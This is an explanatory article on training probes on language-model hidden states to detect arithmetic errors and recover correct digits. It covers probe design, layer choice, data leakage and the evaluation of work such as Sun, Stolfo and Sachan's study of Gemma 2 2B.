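# Probing a language model's hidden states to detect errors and recover correct answers

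## What a probe is and what it can be asked

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a larger neural network computes internally. Researchers train probes on language models to find out what a model's internal state contains beyond the answer it prints. A probe can sometimes use this information to predict that an answer is wrong or to recover the right one.

Suppose a model is asked for 327 + 471 and answers 898 instead of 798. One kind of probe would output a warning that the answer is wrong. Another would output 7 as the correct hundreds digit. The warning is enough to send the sum to a calculator. The digit would correct the answer directly, but only if the probe is right when the model is wrong, and high accuracy on sums the model gets right is no evidence that it is.

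The slip is realistic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Every model that had to add without running code became less accurate as the numbers grew. One common fault was the "close carry" error, in which the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. In 327 + 471, the tens column adds up to 9, so a false carry turns 798 into 898.

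Small models also get short sums wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 319,972 sums of two numbers with totals below 1,000. It got 3,329 (1.04%) wrong, and all but one of the wrong totals had the wrong hundreds digit. In a word problem, the same model added 771, 611, 505 and 758 and got 2745 instead of 2645.

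### Where the probe's input comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in Gemma's case, single digits. Virtually all modern language models use the Transformer design, whose most common variant learns by predicting the next word of a text (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately.

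Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is the hidden state, and that is what the probe gets as input. After layer ℓ the hidden state of a token is

$$h_\ell = e + (a_1 + m_1) + \dots + (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

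where *e* is the embedding, and *a* and *m* are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. A last step, the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token that could come next, and the model picks its next token from these scores.

Gemma 2 2B splits the text "327+471=" into eight tokens and has 26 layers, so this one sum produces 208 hidden states. Sun and colleagues took theirs from the equals sign, where the model has processed both numbers but has not yet generated any of the answer. The model produces the first digit of the answer from the hidden state at this position.

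### Training and scoring

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the set-up in general terms. There is a model, already trained, that produces a hidden state for each input, and there is a second classifier that maps the hidden state to some property of interest. The model itself stays fixed. To build a digit probe for sums, a researcher runs the model on several hundred of them, saves the hidden state at the equals sign each time, and attaches a label, here a digit. The simplest workable probe of this kind holds one weight vector for each digit from 0 to 9, multiplies each with the hidden state *h*, and outputs the digit with the highest product:

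$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_i \, (w_i \cdot h)$$

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. A probe that detects errors instead of predicting a digit needs only one weight vector and a function that maps the vector's product with the hidden state to a number between 0 and 1.

The meaningful score for a probe is its score on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Sun and colleagues trained on 70% of 800 sums and tested on the other 30%. Held-out testing is essential here because a hidden state in Gemma 2 2B has more than 2,000 numbers, and the training set has only 560 sums. When each example has more numbers than there are examples, even a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones.

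Accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the probe is right. It can be misleading for error detection when errors are rare. Gemma gets about 1 in 100 of its short sums wrong, so a detector that labels every answer correct is about 99% accurate but never finds an error. Sun and colleagues therefore evaluated their error detectors on data with about as many wrong answers as right ones, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

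AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem in another way. It is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The detector's accuracy, however, depends on the threshold for flagging an answer as wrong. It classifies three of the five answers correctly if it flags scores above 0.5, and four if it flags scores above 0.35.

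A detector with a good AUROC can still be impractical when errors are rare. At Gemma's error rate, a detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would raise about 94 true alarms and 990 false ones on 10,000 sums.

### Three things the labels can stand for

The labels determine what a probe learns to predict, and they can change while the hidden states stay the same. For the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, there are three candidate labels.

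| The model prints | Model output | Ground-truth value | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 798 | 7 | 7 | yes |
| 898 | 8 | 7 | no |

The model output is the digit the model is about to print, right or wrong, and the ground-truth value is the correct digit. Whether the two match is a yes-or-no label, and a probe trained to predict that label is an error detector. Another way to detect errors, which doesn't need this label, is to train one probe to predict the output and another to predict the ground truth, then flag an error when their predictions differ.

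In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for all three on final-layer hidden states from the same model (Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba), at the same digit, while it added three ten-digit numbers. The probe for the model output reached 98.81%, the one for the ground truth 94.85%, and the one for correctness 82.41%. The correctness score is weaker than it looks beside the others, since guessing gives 50% for a yes-or-no label and 10% for a digit. The high score for the output is almost expected at the final layer, because the unembedding turns the same vector into that digit. Wen and colleagues explain that the correctness score is low because most wrong answers lie in a zone between two neighbouring digits. On their account, the hidden state changes gradually from safe cases to doubtful ones and has no separate error flag.

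The ground-truth probe's accuracy needs the most careful interpretation, because the output and the ground truth are the same digit whenever the model is right. A probe that had only learned to copy the model's output would score as high as the model itself, which is 99% for Gemma on an unselected set of short sums. Testing the probe on sums the model gets wrong is the only way to tell whether it recovers the correct digit or repeats the model's output.

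### Decodable, additional, used

When a probe passes its held-out test, that is evidence that some information is decodable, meaning that a probe of that kind can recover it from the hidden states of new examples. The claim should specify the kind of probe, because a powerful enough classifier could compute the answer itself. For example, the text "327+471" already determines the answer 798, so such a classifier could learn to add the numbers from any layer that preserves them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the general point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw code contains at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could recognise the lion from it quickly enough to escape. Similarly, a network's layers add no information about the input, but rearrange it until a simple classifier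 can extract what matters.

Errors are partly predictable from the question alone, so a probe can predict them without showing that the hidden states add anything to the visible text. Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors are largely independent of one another. If a model slips on each close-carry column with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A few lines of code that count these columns can therefore rank sums by risk without access to the model, and a probe may be doing little more than that.

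*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore measures a conditional gain. One first builds the best detector one can from everything outside the hidden states, such as the question, the answer and the probabilities the model gave its own words, then adds the hidden states and records the rise in AUROC:

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

Here *S\** stands for the outside information and *H* for the hidden states. Whether hidden states appear to add information can depend on what *S\** includes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested detectors that predict correctness before the model states an answer. Adding hidden states to a detector that used only the output probabilities raised its AUROC by 0.153. When the detector also used features of the question, the gain shrank to about 0.05, which the data could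 not distinguish from zero. The hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for the output probabilities and question features together.

Neither result shows that the model uses the information, in the sense that changing it inside the model would change the answer accordingly. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model is trained, so its success is evidence only about the hidden state, not about what later layers do with it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which networks learned a task from data where a certain property never varied. The property could not help them with the task, but probes could still recover it from their hidden states.

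Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the hidden states. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this for carries, using a direction in the hidden states that a probe had found to indicate whether a carry was coming in. It shifted the hidden states along that direction in 73 addition problems where switching the carry should change a single digit, and compared the effect with that of equally large shifts in random directions. Shifting along the carry direction was not enough by itself to control the answer, but the model may use carry information in some other form.

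How many of these claims someone needs to establish depends on their purpose. To detect errors, it is enough that the hidden states improve on signals that are easier to obtain, even if the model doesn't use the information they contain. But saying that a model "knew" the right digit and failed to print it is a claim about what information the model uses, and a probe's accuracy can't establish that.

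### Early history

Probing is older than today's language models. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from fixed vectors for single words. A year later, Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on each layer of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured.

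The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). The first networks they diagnosed were tiny ones that did arithmetic, reading expressions such as (5 − (2 + 3)) one symbol at a time. Hupkes and colleagues asked whether such a network keeps a running total or stores the result of each bracket for later. Their probes predicted the running total closely (a correlation of 0.95 with the true values) and the bracket results much less well (0.52). They concluded that the network roughly computes a running total. Belinkov's survey later questioned the inference that a network computes a quantity because a probe can decode it.

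Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a probe to tell true sentences from false ones. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" (true) or "34" (false), then trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, each at its best layer. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, accuracy at the best layer was only 64%, but the AUROC was 0.76. The probe ranked these sentences better than it classified them because its cut-off labeled too many as true. Choosing the cut-off on a separate part of the sentences raised accuracy to 71%.

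Azaria and Mitchell took their results as a sign that models internally represent whether a statement is accurate. Later work has disputed this. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested the limits of their probe, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the result is true. If so, such a probe could miss a falsehood that the model recalls as readily as a fact.

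Probes are in practical use despite the dispute. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs them on live traffic and can stop a response while the model is still generating it. The library does not include trained probes, so users have to supply their own.

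## Building the probe: examples, token, layer and classifier

Building a probe requires choosing the examples, the token and layer that supply the hidden state, and the kind of classifier. Sun and colleagues trained probes in a study small enough to repeat on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, where their longest probe training run took an hour.

### Examples

Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on nearly all of the 320,400 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000. Their prompt included two worked examples to keep the model's answers in one format. Nearly every error affected the hundreds digit, so they made that digit the target of their probes. They then sampled 800 sums with a mix of right and wrong answers, taking 100 for each hundreds digit the model gave, from 2 to 9. They trained the probes on 560 of these sums and tested them on the other 240.

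A random sample of 800 would contain about eight errors, with two or three in the test set, which is too few to measure how well a probe does on wrong answers. The digits would also be unbalanced. Only 5,050 of the possible pairs have a total in the 200s, while 75,050 have one in the 900s, so a probe that always output 9 would be right 23% of the time. Balancing the sample puts roughly 120 errors in the test set. If a probe gets 90% of those right, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the test can distinguish a good probe from guessing but can't reliably rank two good probes.

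Balancing removes the true error rate, so accuracy on the balanced set doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in ordinary use. It can also hide differences between the sums the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Bie and colleagues found that leading models tend to make mistakes at close carries. Wen and colleagues likewise trace most wrong digits to the carry: a digit that is one too low points to a missed carry, and one that is one too high points to an unneeded carry. If Gemma's errors follow this pattern, most of the wrong sums have a tens column that adds up to 9 or 10, compared with only about one in five random sums. A probe could then score well just by recognising these error-prone sums. Sun and colleagues balanced the printed digit and the correctness of the answer, but not the carries. A stricter sample would pair each wrong sum with a correct one that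 has the same close carries.

For arithmetic problems, a program can label the model's answers by computing the correct results. For questions answered in free text, researchers usually check whether the output contains the reference answer, which produces some wrong labels. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that their grader had marked some correct answers wrong, such as "true" where the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels changed the reported figures by at most 1.8 percentage points, but differences between competing probes are often no larger.

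### Token

For a sum, the equals sign is the natural place to probe. How much of the answer the hidden state there must determine depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the state only has to determine the hundreds digit. A probe for the tens digit would do better one token later, at the hundreds digit the model has just written. Llama 3 has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so its state at the equals sign must determine the whole total.

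In a longer answer the right place is less obvious. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, proposed the "exact answer tokens", meaning the tokens that would make the answer right or wrong if someone changed them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". They trained linear error detectors at several positions and compared their AUROCs, here for trivia questions (TriviaQA) and mathematics problems:

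| Position of the hidden state | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token was the best of the three each time, though for Llama on trivia it beat the last generated token by only 0.02. Using it requires finding it in the output. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the output for the reference answer and, if it wasn't there, asked a language model to extract the short answer. A deployed detector has no reference answer, so it would have to run the extractor on every output. That would also remove a possible bias, since the two-step search finds the token differently depending on whether the answer is correct. In a trial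 with 1,000 trivia questions, the four models they studied could extract their own answers 95% to 99% of the time.

Before the model generates an answer, a probe on the last token of the prompt can estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong. But the probe's input is the same whatever the model then writes, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question. If the model samples five answers and gets two right, the probe gives all five the same score.

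Another option is the marker that ends the model's turn. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used it because it is the same token in every example and has little meaning of its own, so differences between hidden states at that token must come from the preceding text. Printing a few examples is a useful check that the code takes the hidden state from the chosen token. Subhnil and colleagues meant to use one token for each step of a long solution, but report that in about half of the solutions, the token for the final step was in an earlier step.

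### Layer

Sun and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of Gemma's 26 layers. At layer 15 the hidden states for different hundreds digits were still mixed, and by layer 25 they had formed clusters. The probes' accuracy at predicting the digit the model output levelled off at around 92% in the last four or five layers.

Studies of how models add help explain why the digit appears so late. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) traced the process in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy information about the two numbers to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build a representation of the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the next token. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that in Llama, probes begin to detect the sum at the last token around layer 15, when information about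 the two numbers reaches that token. A probe at the equals sign can't detect the sum in much earlier layers because the model has not yet computed it there.

For other tasks the best layer is often earlier. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, probed five models for the correct answer to multiple-choice science questions and recommend a depth of about 65% to 70%. The layers they selected lay between 56% and 70%, but they tried no settings below 60%, so their search could not have found a much earlier optimum. Subhnil and colleagues settled on layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers for mathematical reasoning, about two-thirds of the way through. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found more variation. With the hidden state taken after the answer, the median best depth was 68% for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and 89%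 for the largest. The best layer's distance from the end varied less, at 7 to 11 layers. A depth of 65% to 70% is a reasonable place to start a search, but searching only there would have missed Sun and colleagues' best layers for digits.

The usual way to choose a layer is to train a probe at each one and keep the layer whose probe does best on validation data, which is separate from the training and test examples. Choosing on the test set inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose probes at five layers each have a true accuracy of 92% and the test set has 240 examples. If chance affected each layer independently, the best of the five would score about 2 points above its true accuracy. In practice neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller. Mrykhin and Malykh avoided this inflation by setting aside 1,000 validation questions for each dataset.

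Choosing a layer on validation data can also go wrong. With a small validation set, the choice is noisy. For Llama 3.2 1B, Armstrong and colleagues' validation split picked a layer where the probe chose the right answer 44.7% of the time, although another layer reached 53.2%. The problem is more serious when the validation examples share a shortcut with the training examples. von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, which for two of the lie detectors they tested meant layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on data from a model instructed to be honest or dishonest, the other on the answers "Yes" and "No" to a single question. An early layer is probably enough to tell such examples apart. When they chose the layer on a different dataset, one of role-played deception, the best layers were 22 and 36.

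### Why digits lie on a circle

The best shape for a digit probe depends on how the model arranges numbers internally. Errors in arithmetic suggest that the model does not simply place numbers along a line in order of size. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model stored totals as slightly noisy positions on a line, it would more often be off by 1 or 2.

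They then tested whether each digit has its own circle, with its ten possible values spaced 36 degrees apart. Their probes recovered every digit of held-out numbers up to 2,000 with an average accuracy of 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B. When they wrote the same numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, except in base 5 (67% and 72%). A probe with a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

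Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a related shape, a helix that combines a line with several circles. In their model the hidden state for a number *a* is

$$h_a = C \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

where the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *C* is a matrix that they fit by linear regression. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. The two accounts differ on the tens digit. From 49 to 50, a circle for the tens digit jumps by 36 degrees, while the circle with period 100 turns by only 3.6.

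A circle suits digits because they wrap around. Adding 1 to 9 gives 0 and a carry, and 9 and 0 are neighbours on a circle. Adding a number then means rotating by its angle. Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately also protects against noise. If the model stores the whole value on a line, a 1% error turns 120 into 121, but an error of that size is too small to change a digit stored separately.

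*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like number codes in six models reading ordinary text. But models don't always encode digits in a circle, even when they have learned addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two such models, using a circular probe to recover the last digit from the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The probe was right 84% of the time for the model trained on nine-digit sums. For the model trained on three-digit sums it was right 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

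### Five probes

Each of Gemma 2 2B's hidden states has 2,304 numbers, which determines the size of the probes. Sun and colleagues tested the first four probes in this table, and Armstrong and colleagues used a version of the fifth.

| Probe | Output for hidden state *h* | What training minimises | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $w \cdot h + b$, rounded | squared error, plus a penalty on large weights | 2,305 |
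| Ten-way logistic regression | the digit *i* with the largest $w_i \cdot h$ | cross-entropy | 23,040 |
| MLP with 512 hidden units | the digit with the largest entry of $W_2^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^\top h + b_1) + b_2$ | cross-entropy | 1,185,290 |
| Circular probe | $\frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\ w_2 \cdot h)$, rounded | smooth L1 | 4,608 |
| Difference of class means | $\delta \cdot h$, compared with a threshold | nothing (two averages) | 2,304 and a threshold |

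Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct digit, so it is large when the probe is confidently wrong. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the MLP's two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the probe would be no more flexible than logistic regression. Smooth L1 grows quadratically with small errors and linearly with large ones.

The circular probe is easy to work through by hand. It has two weight vectors, and their products with the hidden state are coordinates on a plane. Suppose *w*₁ · *h* = 0.59 and *w*₂ · *h* = −0.81. The first is the vertical coordinate and the second the horizontal one, so the point lies up and to the left of the centre. The function atan2 gives its angle, counted anticlockwise from the right:

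$$\theta = \mathrm{atan2}(0.59,\ -0.81) \approx 144^\circ, \qquad \hat{y} = 144 \times \frac{10}{360} = 4$$

The probe therefore outputs 4. The distance from the centre makes no difference, and any angle between 126 and 162 degrees would round to the same digit.

The loss that Sun and colleagues used overstates errors where the circle wraps around from 9 to 0. If the true digit is 0 and the probe outputs 9.9, the point is almost in the right place on the circle, but the loss treats the error as 9.9. This matters little for their totals, which never begin with 0. For a digit that can be 0, Levy and Geva's version is safer. It uses least squares to fit the two coordinates directly to the cosine and sine of the digit's angle, so a point close to the right place on the circle gets a small error.

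Linear regression did poorly at every layer in Sun and colleagues' tests, while logistic regression, which also uses only weighted sums, did about as well as the MLP. The circle explains much of this. Linear regression needs one direction along which the digits run in order from 0 to 9, but as one goes around a circle, the position along any fixed direction rises and then falls again. If all ten digits lay perfectly on a circle and were equally common, the best linear prediction would be

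$$\hat{y} = 4.5 - \cos\theta - 3.08\,\sin\theta$$

This gives 3.5 for 0 and 4, 1.9 for 1 and 3, and 1.3 for 2. After rounding, eight of the ten digits are wrong, and the other two (4 and 5) fall on a rounding boundary. Sun and colleagues' sample had only the digits 2 to 9, and the best linear fit to a perfect circle would get four of those eight right, so the circle can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the probe had to fit 2,305 numbers to 560 noisy examples and then come within half a unit of the right digit.

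Logistic regression has a weight vector for each digit, which can point towards that digit's place on the circle. For the point in the worked example, the dot product is 1.00 with the vector for 4 and 0.81 with the vectors for 3 and 5, so the classifier predicts 4. Logistic regression would work equally well if the digits lay in ten unrelated directions, so only the circular probe's success is evidence of a circle, because that probe can use only the angle in a plane.

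The difference of class means suits yes-or-no labels such as right and wrong. In its simplest form, one averages the hidden states of the correct answers, subtracts the average for the wrong ones, and scores a new answer by its product with the resulting direction. Armstrong and colleagues took the difference within each question before averaging:

$$\delta \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h(Q_i, A_i^+) - \operatorname{mean}_{w}\, h(Q_i, w)\Big]$$

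Here $A_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $Q_i$ and *w* runs over the wrong ones. They first scale each hidden state to length 1. Both terms come from the same question, so the subtraction cancels much of the information about its topic. When they subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer instead, the direction mostly captured whether there was an answer at all. With Gemma 2 2B, that direction picked the right option for 27.6% of the science questions, compared with 66.5% when they subtracted wrong answers. Using a hundred questions instead of fifty did not improve accuracy in the three models where they tried it.

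Sun and colleagues detected errors from disagreement between two digit probes. They trained some pairs separately, but they also trained a pair of circular probes jointly, with the output σ(θ₁ − θ₂), where σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal angles give an output of exactly 0.5, which is neither "right" nor "wrong", so after joint training the two angles may no longer correspond to digits. Separate training is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to know which digit the probe predicts is correct.

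### How large a probe to use

A larger probe can find information that the model stores in a more complicated form. It can also memorise the training examples, or learn to do the addition itself. In Sun and colleagues' test of the model's own digit, the circular probe did about as well as the MLP, which has 257 times as many weights. When a small and a large probe score alike, the small one supports the stronger claim that the information is there in a simple form.

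Linear regression, with half the weights of the circular probe, failed where the circular probe succeeded, so matching the probe to the geometry can matter more than the probe's size. If the geometry is unknown, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is a sensible first choice. Orgad and colleagues used it with the default settings of a standard software library and saw no significant difference when they tried others. With very few examples, even logistic regression may be unnecessary. On 200 hidden states from fifty questions, Armstrong and colleagues' averaged direction came within 2.1 points of logistic regression for every model and task they compared.

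Large probes make more sense when there is more data and the input is a sequence. Subhnil and colleagues' main probe is a small Transformer that takes in the hidden states from each step of a solution. It has 15.5 million parameters for the smaller of their two language models and 17.1 million for the larger. They had 144,000 solutions per model to train and test it on.

### Splitting the data

Held-out examples are a fair test only if the probe can't exploit something they share with the training examples. A random split of sums keeps the same sum from appearing in both sets, but with 560 random training sums, roughly four in five of the numbers in the test sums also appear in training. A probe could therefore learn that the model often gets sums with a particular number wrong. The training set can also contain a test sum with its numbers swapped, such as 471 + 327 for 327 + 471.

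The remedy is to split the numbers before forming the sums. If 30% of the numbers are reserved for testing, about 9% of all sums contain only reserved numbers and can go into the test set, and 49% contain none and can go into training. The remaining 42% contain both reserved and unreserved numbers and have to be dropped. If errors are spread evenly, about 300 of Gemma's 3,329 wrong sums would remain for testing and 1,600 for training, more than Sun and colleagues used.

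When a model answers each question several times, all the answers to one question belong in the same set, either training or held-out. Subhnil and colleagues had four solutions to almost every problem, and when they split the solutions at random, 97.6% of the held-out solutions shared a problem with the training set. This is expected, because with 30% held out, the chance that the other three solutions to a problem are all held out too is only 0.3³, or 2.7%.

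A leak can change other findings even when it barely affects the AUROC. Here, the headline AUROC for the smaller model only went from 0.814 to 0.817. But the researchers had also asked whether the probe misses errors more often in solutions that a single step made unrecoverable than in solutions the model could still have rescued, and had decided in advance to count only a difference above 0.08 as an effect. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.037 with the proper split and 0.085 with the leaky one, so it counted as an effect only with the leak.

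A leak through the prompt template is worse, because no split of the data can remove it. Von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers from a model acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther, so the instructions alone revealed the label of every example. When they placed both kinds of answer after the character's instructions, the AUROC of one lie detector fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing. The right and wrong examples should therefore come from the same templates. Sun and colleagues' sums meet this condition, because they all use the same prompt.

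Test data can also leak into the probe through the preparation of the hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* excludes the test questions from preparing the states, choosing the settings and fitting the probe. It first rescales the hidden states and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the directions in which they vary most, then fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The number of directions and the strength of the penalty are chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data, scores the remaining fifth and repeats this until each fifth has been scored. All answers to a question stay in the same fifth.

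## Recovering the correct value when the model outputs a wrong one

Sun and colleagues tested whether a probe can recover the correct hundreds digit in their balanced sample of 800 sums, including those that Gemma 2 2B gets wrong. They used the same hidden states and training procedure as for the probes that predict the model's output digit, but changed the labels to the correct digits. Accuracy again rose with depth. In the last layers, the circular, logistic and MLP probes all passed 90%, close to the accuracy of about 92% they had reached for the model's output digit.

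The result also held for a mixture of additions and subtractions, for numbers up to 99,999, and for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that splits numbers into tokens differently. Accuracy was lower, at 80% to 90%, for sums that Gemma wrote as steps in solving word problems.

If the model answers 327 + 471 with 898, a probe can still decode the correct first digit, 7, from the same vector that yields the incorrect 8. The unembedding compares the final hidden state with one direction for each token, and a probe can use other directions. It is harder to determine whether the model computed the 7 but failed to output it, or the probe computed it from other information in the hidden state.

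### Whether the probe does the addition itself

A probe trained on correct totals could learn to extract the two numbers from the hidden state and add them. Its accuracy would then say little about what the model had computed. To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes at layer 5 to decode the digits of the two numbers:

| | Hundreds digit | Tens digit | Ones digit |
|---|---|---|---|
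| First number | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Second number | 98.3% | 99.6% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues reasoned that if the probes were doing the addition, the probe for the correct total should already do well at layer 5, where both numbers are available. It reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers, which they took as evidence that the model itself computes something about the result. They find it more plausible that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the result than a clean copy of the correct answer. The probe refines this information, while the model's own output step may fail to decode it fully.

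The control does show that the hidden states contained the information needed to compute the sum. If the six digit probes erred independently, all six digits would be right for about 78% of the sums, so a perfect adder using these digits would get the hundreds digit right at least that often.

It doesn't show that a small probe could have learned to add the two numbers. To read off one digit, a probe only has to tell ten groups of hidden states apart, and the 560 training sums contain dozens of examples of most digits. But the hundreds digit of a total depends on at least the hundreds and tens digits of both numbers. With totals below 1,000, those four digits can form more than 3,000 combinations, and the training set covers less than a fifth of them. The probe could not memorise them all, so it would have to learn the rule for carrying.

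How hard it is for a probe to learn addition from layer 5 depends on how the model stores the numbers there. If layer 5 placed each number precisely on a line, a weighted sum would give the total, and even logistic regression could sort the totals into hundreds. If it instead stored each digit on its own circle, the probe would also have to learn when the tens digits produce a carry, which is much harder with 560 examples. The failure at layer 5 therefore shows only that these probes, with this much training data, did not learn addition from layer 5's representation of the numbers.

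The control does not rule out a weaker version of the rival explanation. By layer 25, the model may have stored the hundreds-column sum and the carry separately. The probe could then add them, which is much easier than adding two three-digit numbers, even if the model never combined them correctly. This would fit Sun and colleagues' description of the probe as refining partial information.

Two further controls would be more direct. One is to train the same MLP on the digits of the numbers themselves, with the same 560 examples, and see whether it learns to add. The other is to train a late-layer probe to predict something the model has no reason to compute, such as the hundreds digit of the difference between the two numbers. If the probe did as well on the difference as on the sum, it would probably be doing the arithmetic itself.

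Wen and colleagues provide some evidence from a much larger training set of about 8,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They trained MLP probes at every layer of Qwen3-4B, using the hidden states from which the model writes each digit of the total. Accuracy for the correct digit stayed close to chance through layer 23 and jumped at layer 24. Accuracy for the sum of the column's three digits, without any carry, jumped at the same layer, although a probe with access to those digits should learn their sum easily. The early hidden states may not yet have contained the next column's digits, since in a visualisation these states grouped mainly by the digit the model had just written.

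In the same experiments, Wen and colleagues applied the unembedding directly to intermediate hidden states, a technique known as the logit lens. From layer 24 to layer 29, the probes were accurate but the logit lens was mostly wrong. The logit lens caught up from layer 30 onwards. A probe can therefore decode the digit several layers before it is in the form the unembedding needs. The model went on to get most of these digits right, so the gap alone is not evidence that it holds correct answers it fails to output.

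### Accuracy on the wrong sums alone

Overall accuracy mixes the sums the model gets wrong, which are the real test of a ground-truth probe, with sums on which the probe can simply repeat the model's output. If *e* is the share of wrong sums in the test data, overall accuracy *A* is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two groups:

$$A = (1-e)\,A_{\text{right}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the error-only accuracy. It is lowest, for a given *A*, when the probe makes all its mistakes on the wrong sums, so that $A_{\text{right}}$ is 1. Solving for it then gives a guaranteed minimum:

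$$A_{\text{wrong}} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-A}{e}$$

About half of the sums in Sun and colleagues' data are wrong, so an overall accuracy of 90% implies an error-only accuracy of at least 80%. In their test set of 240 sums, a probe with this accuracy makes 24 mistakes. Even if all 24 fell among the 120 or so wrong sums, it would still be right on 96 of them. A probe that only copied the model's output would be right on none of them and would score 50% overall. The bound quickly becomes useless as errors get rarer:

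| Overall accuracy of the probe | Share of wrong sums | Minimum error-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% |
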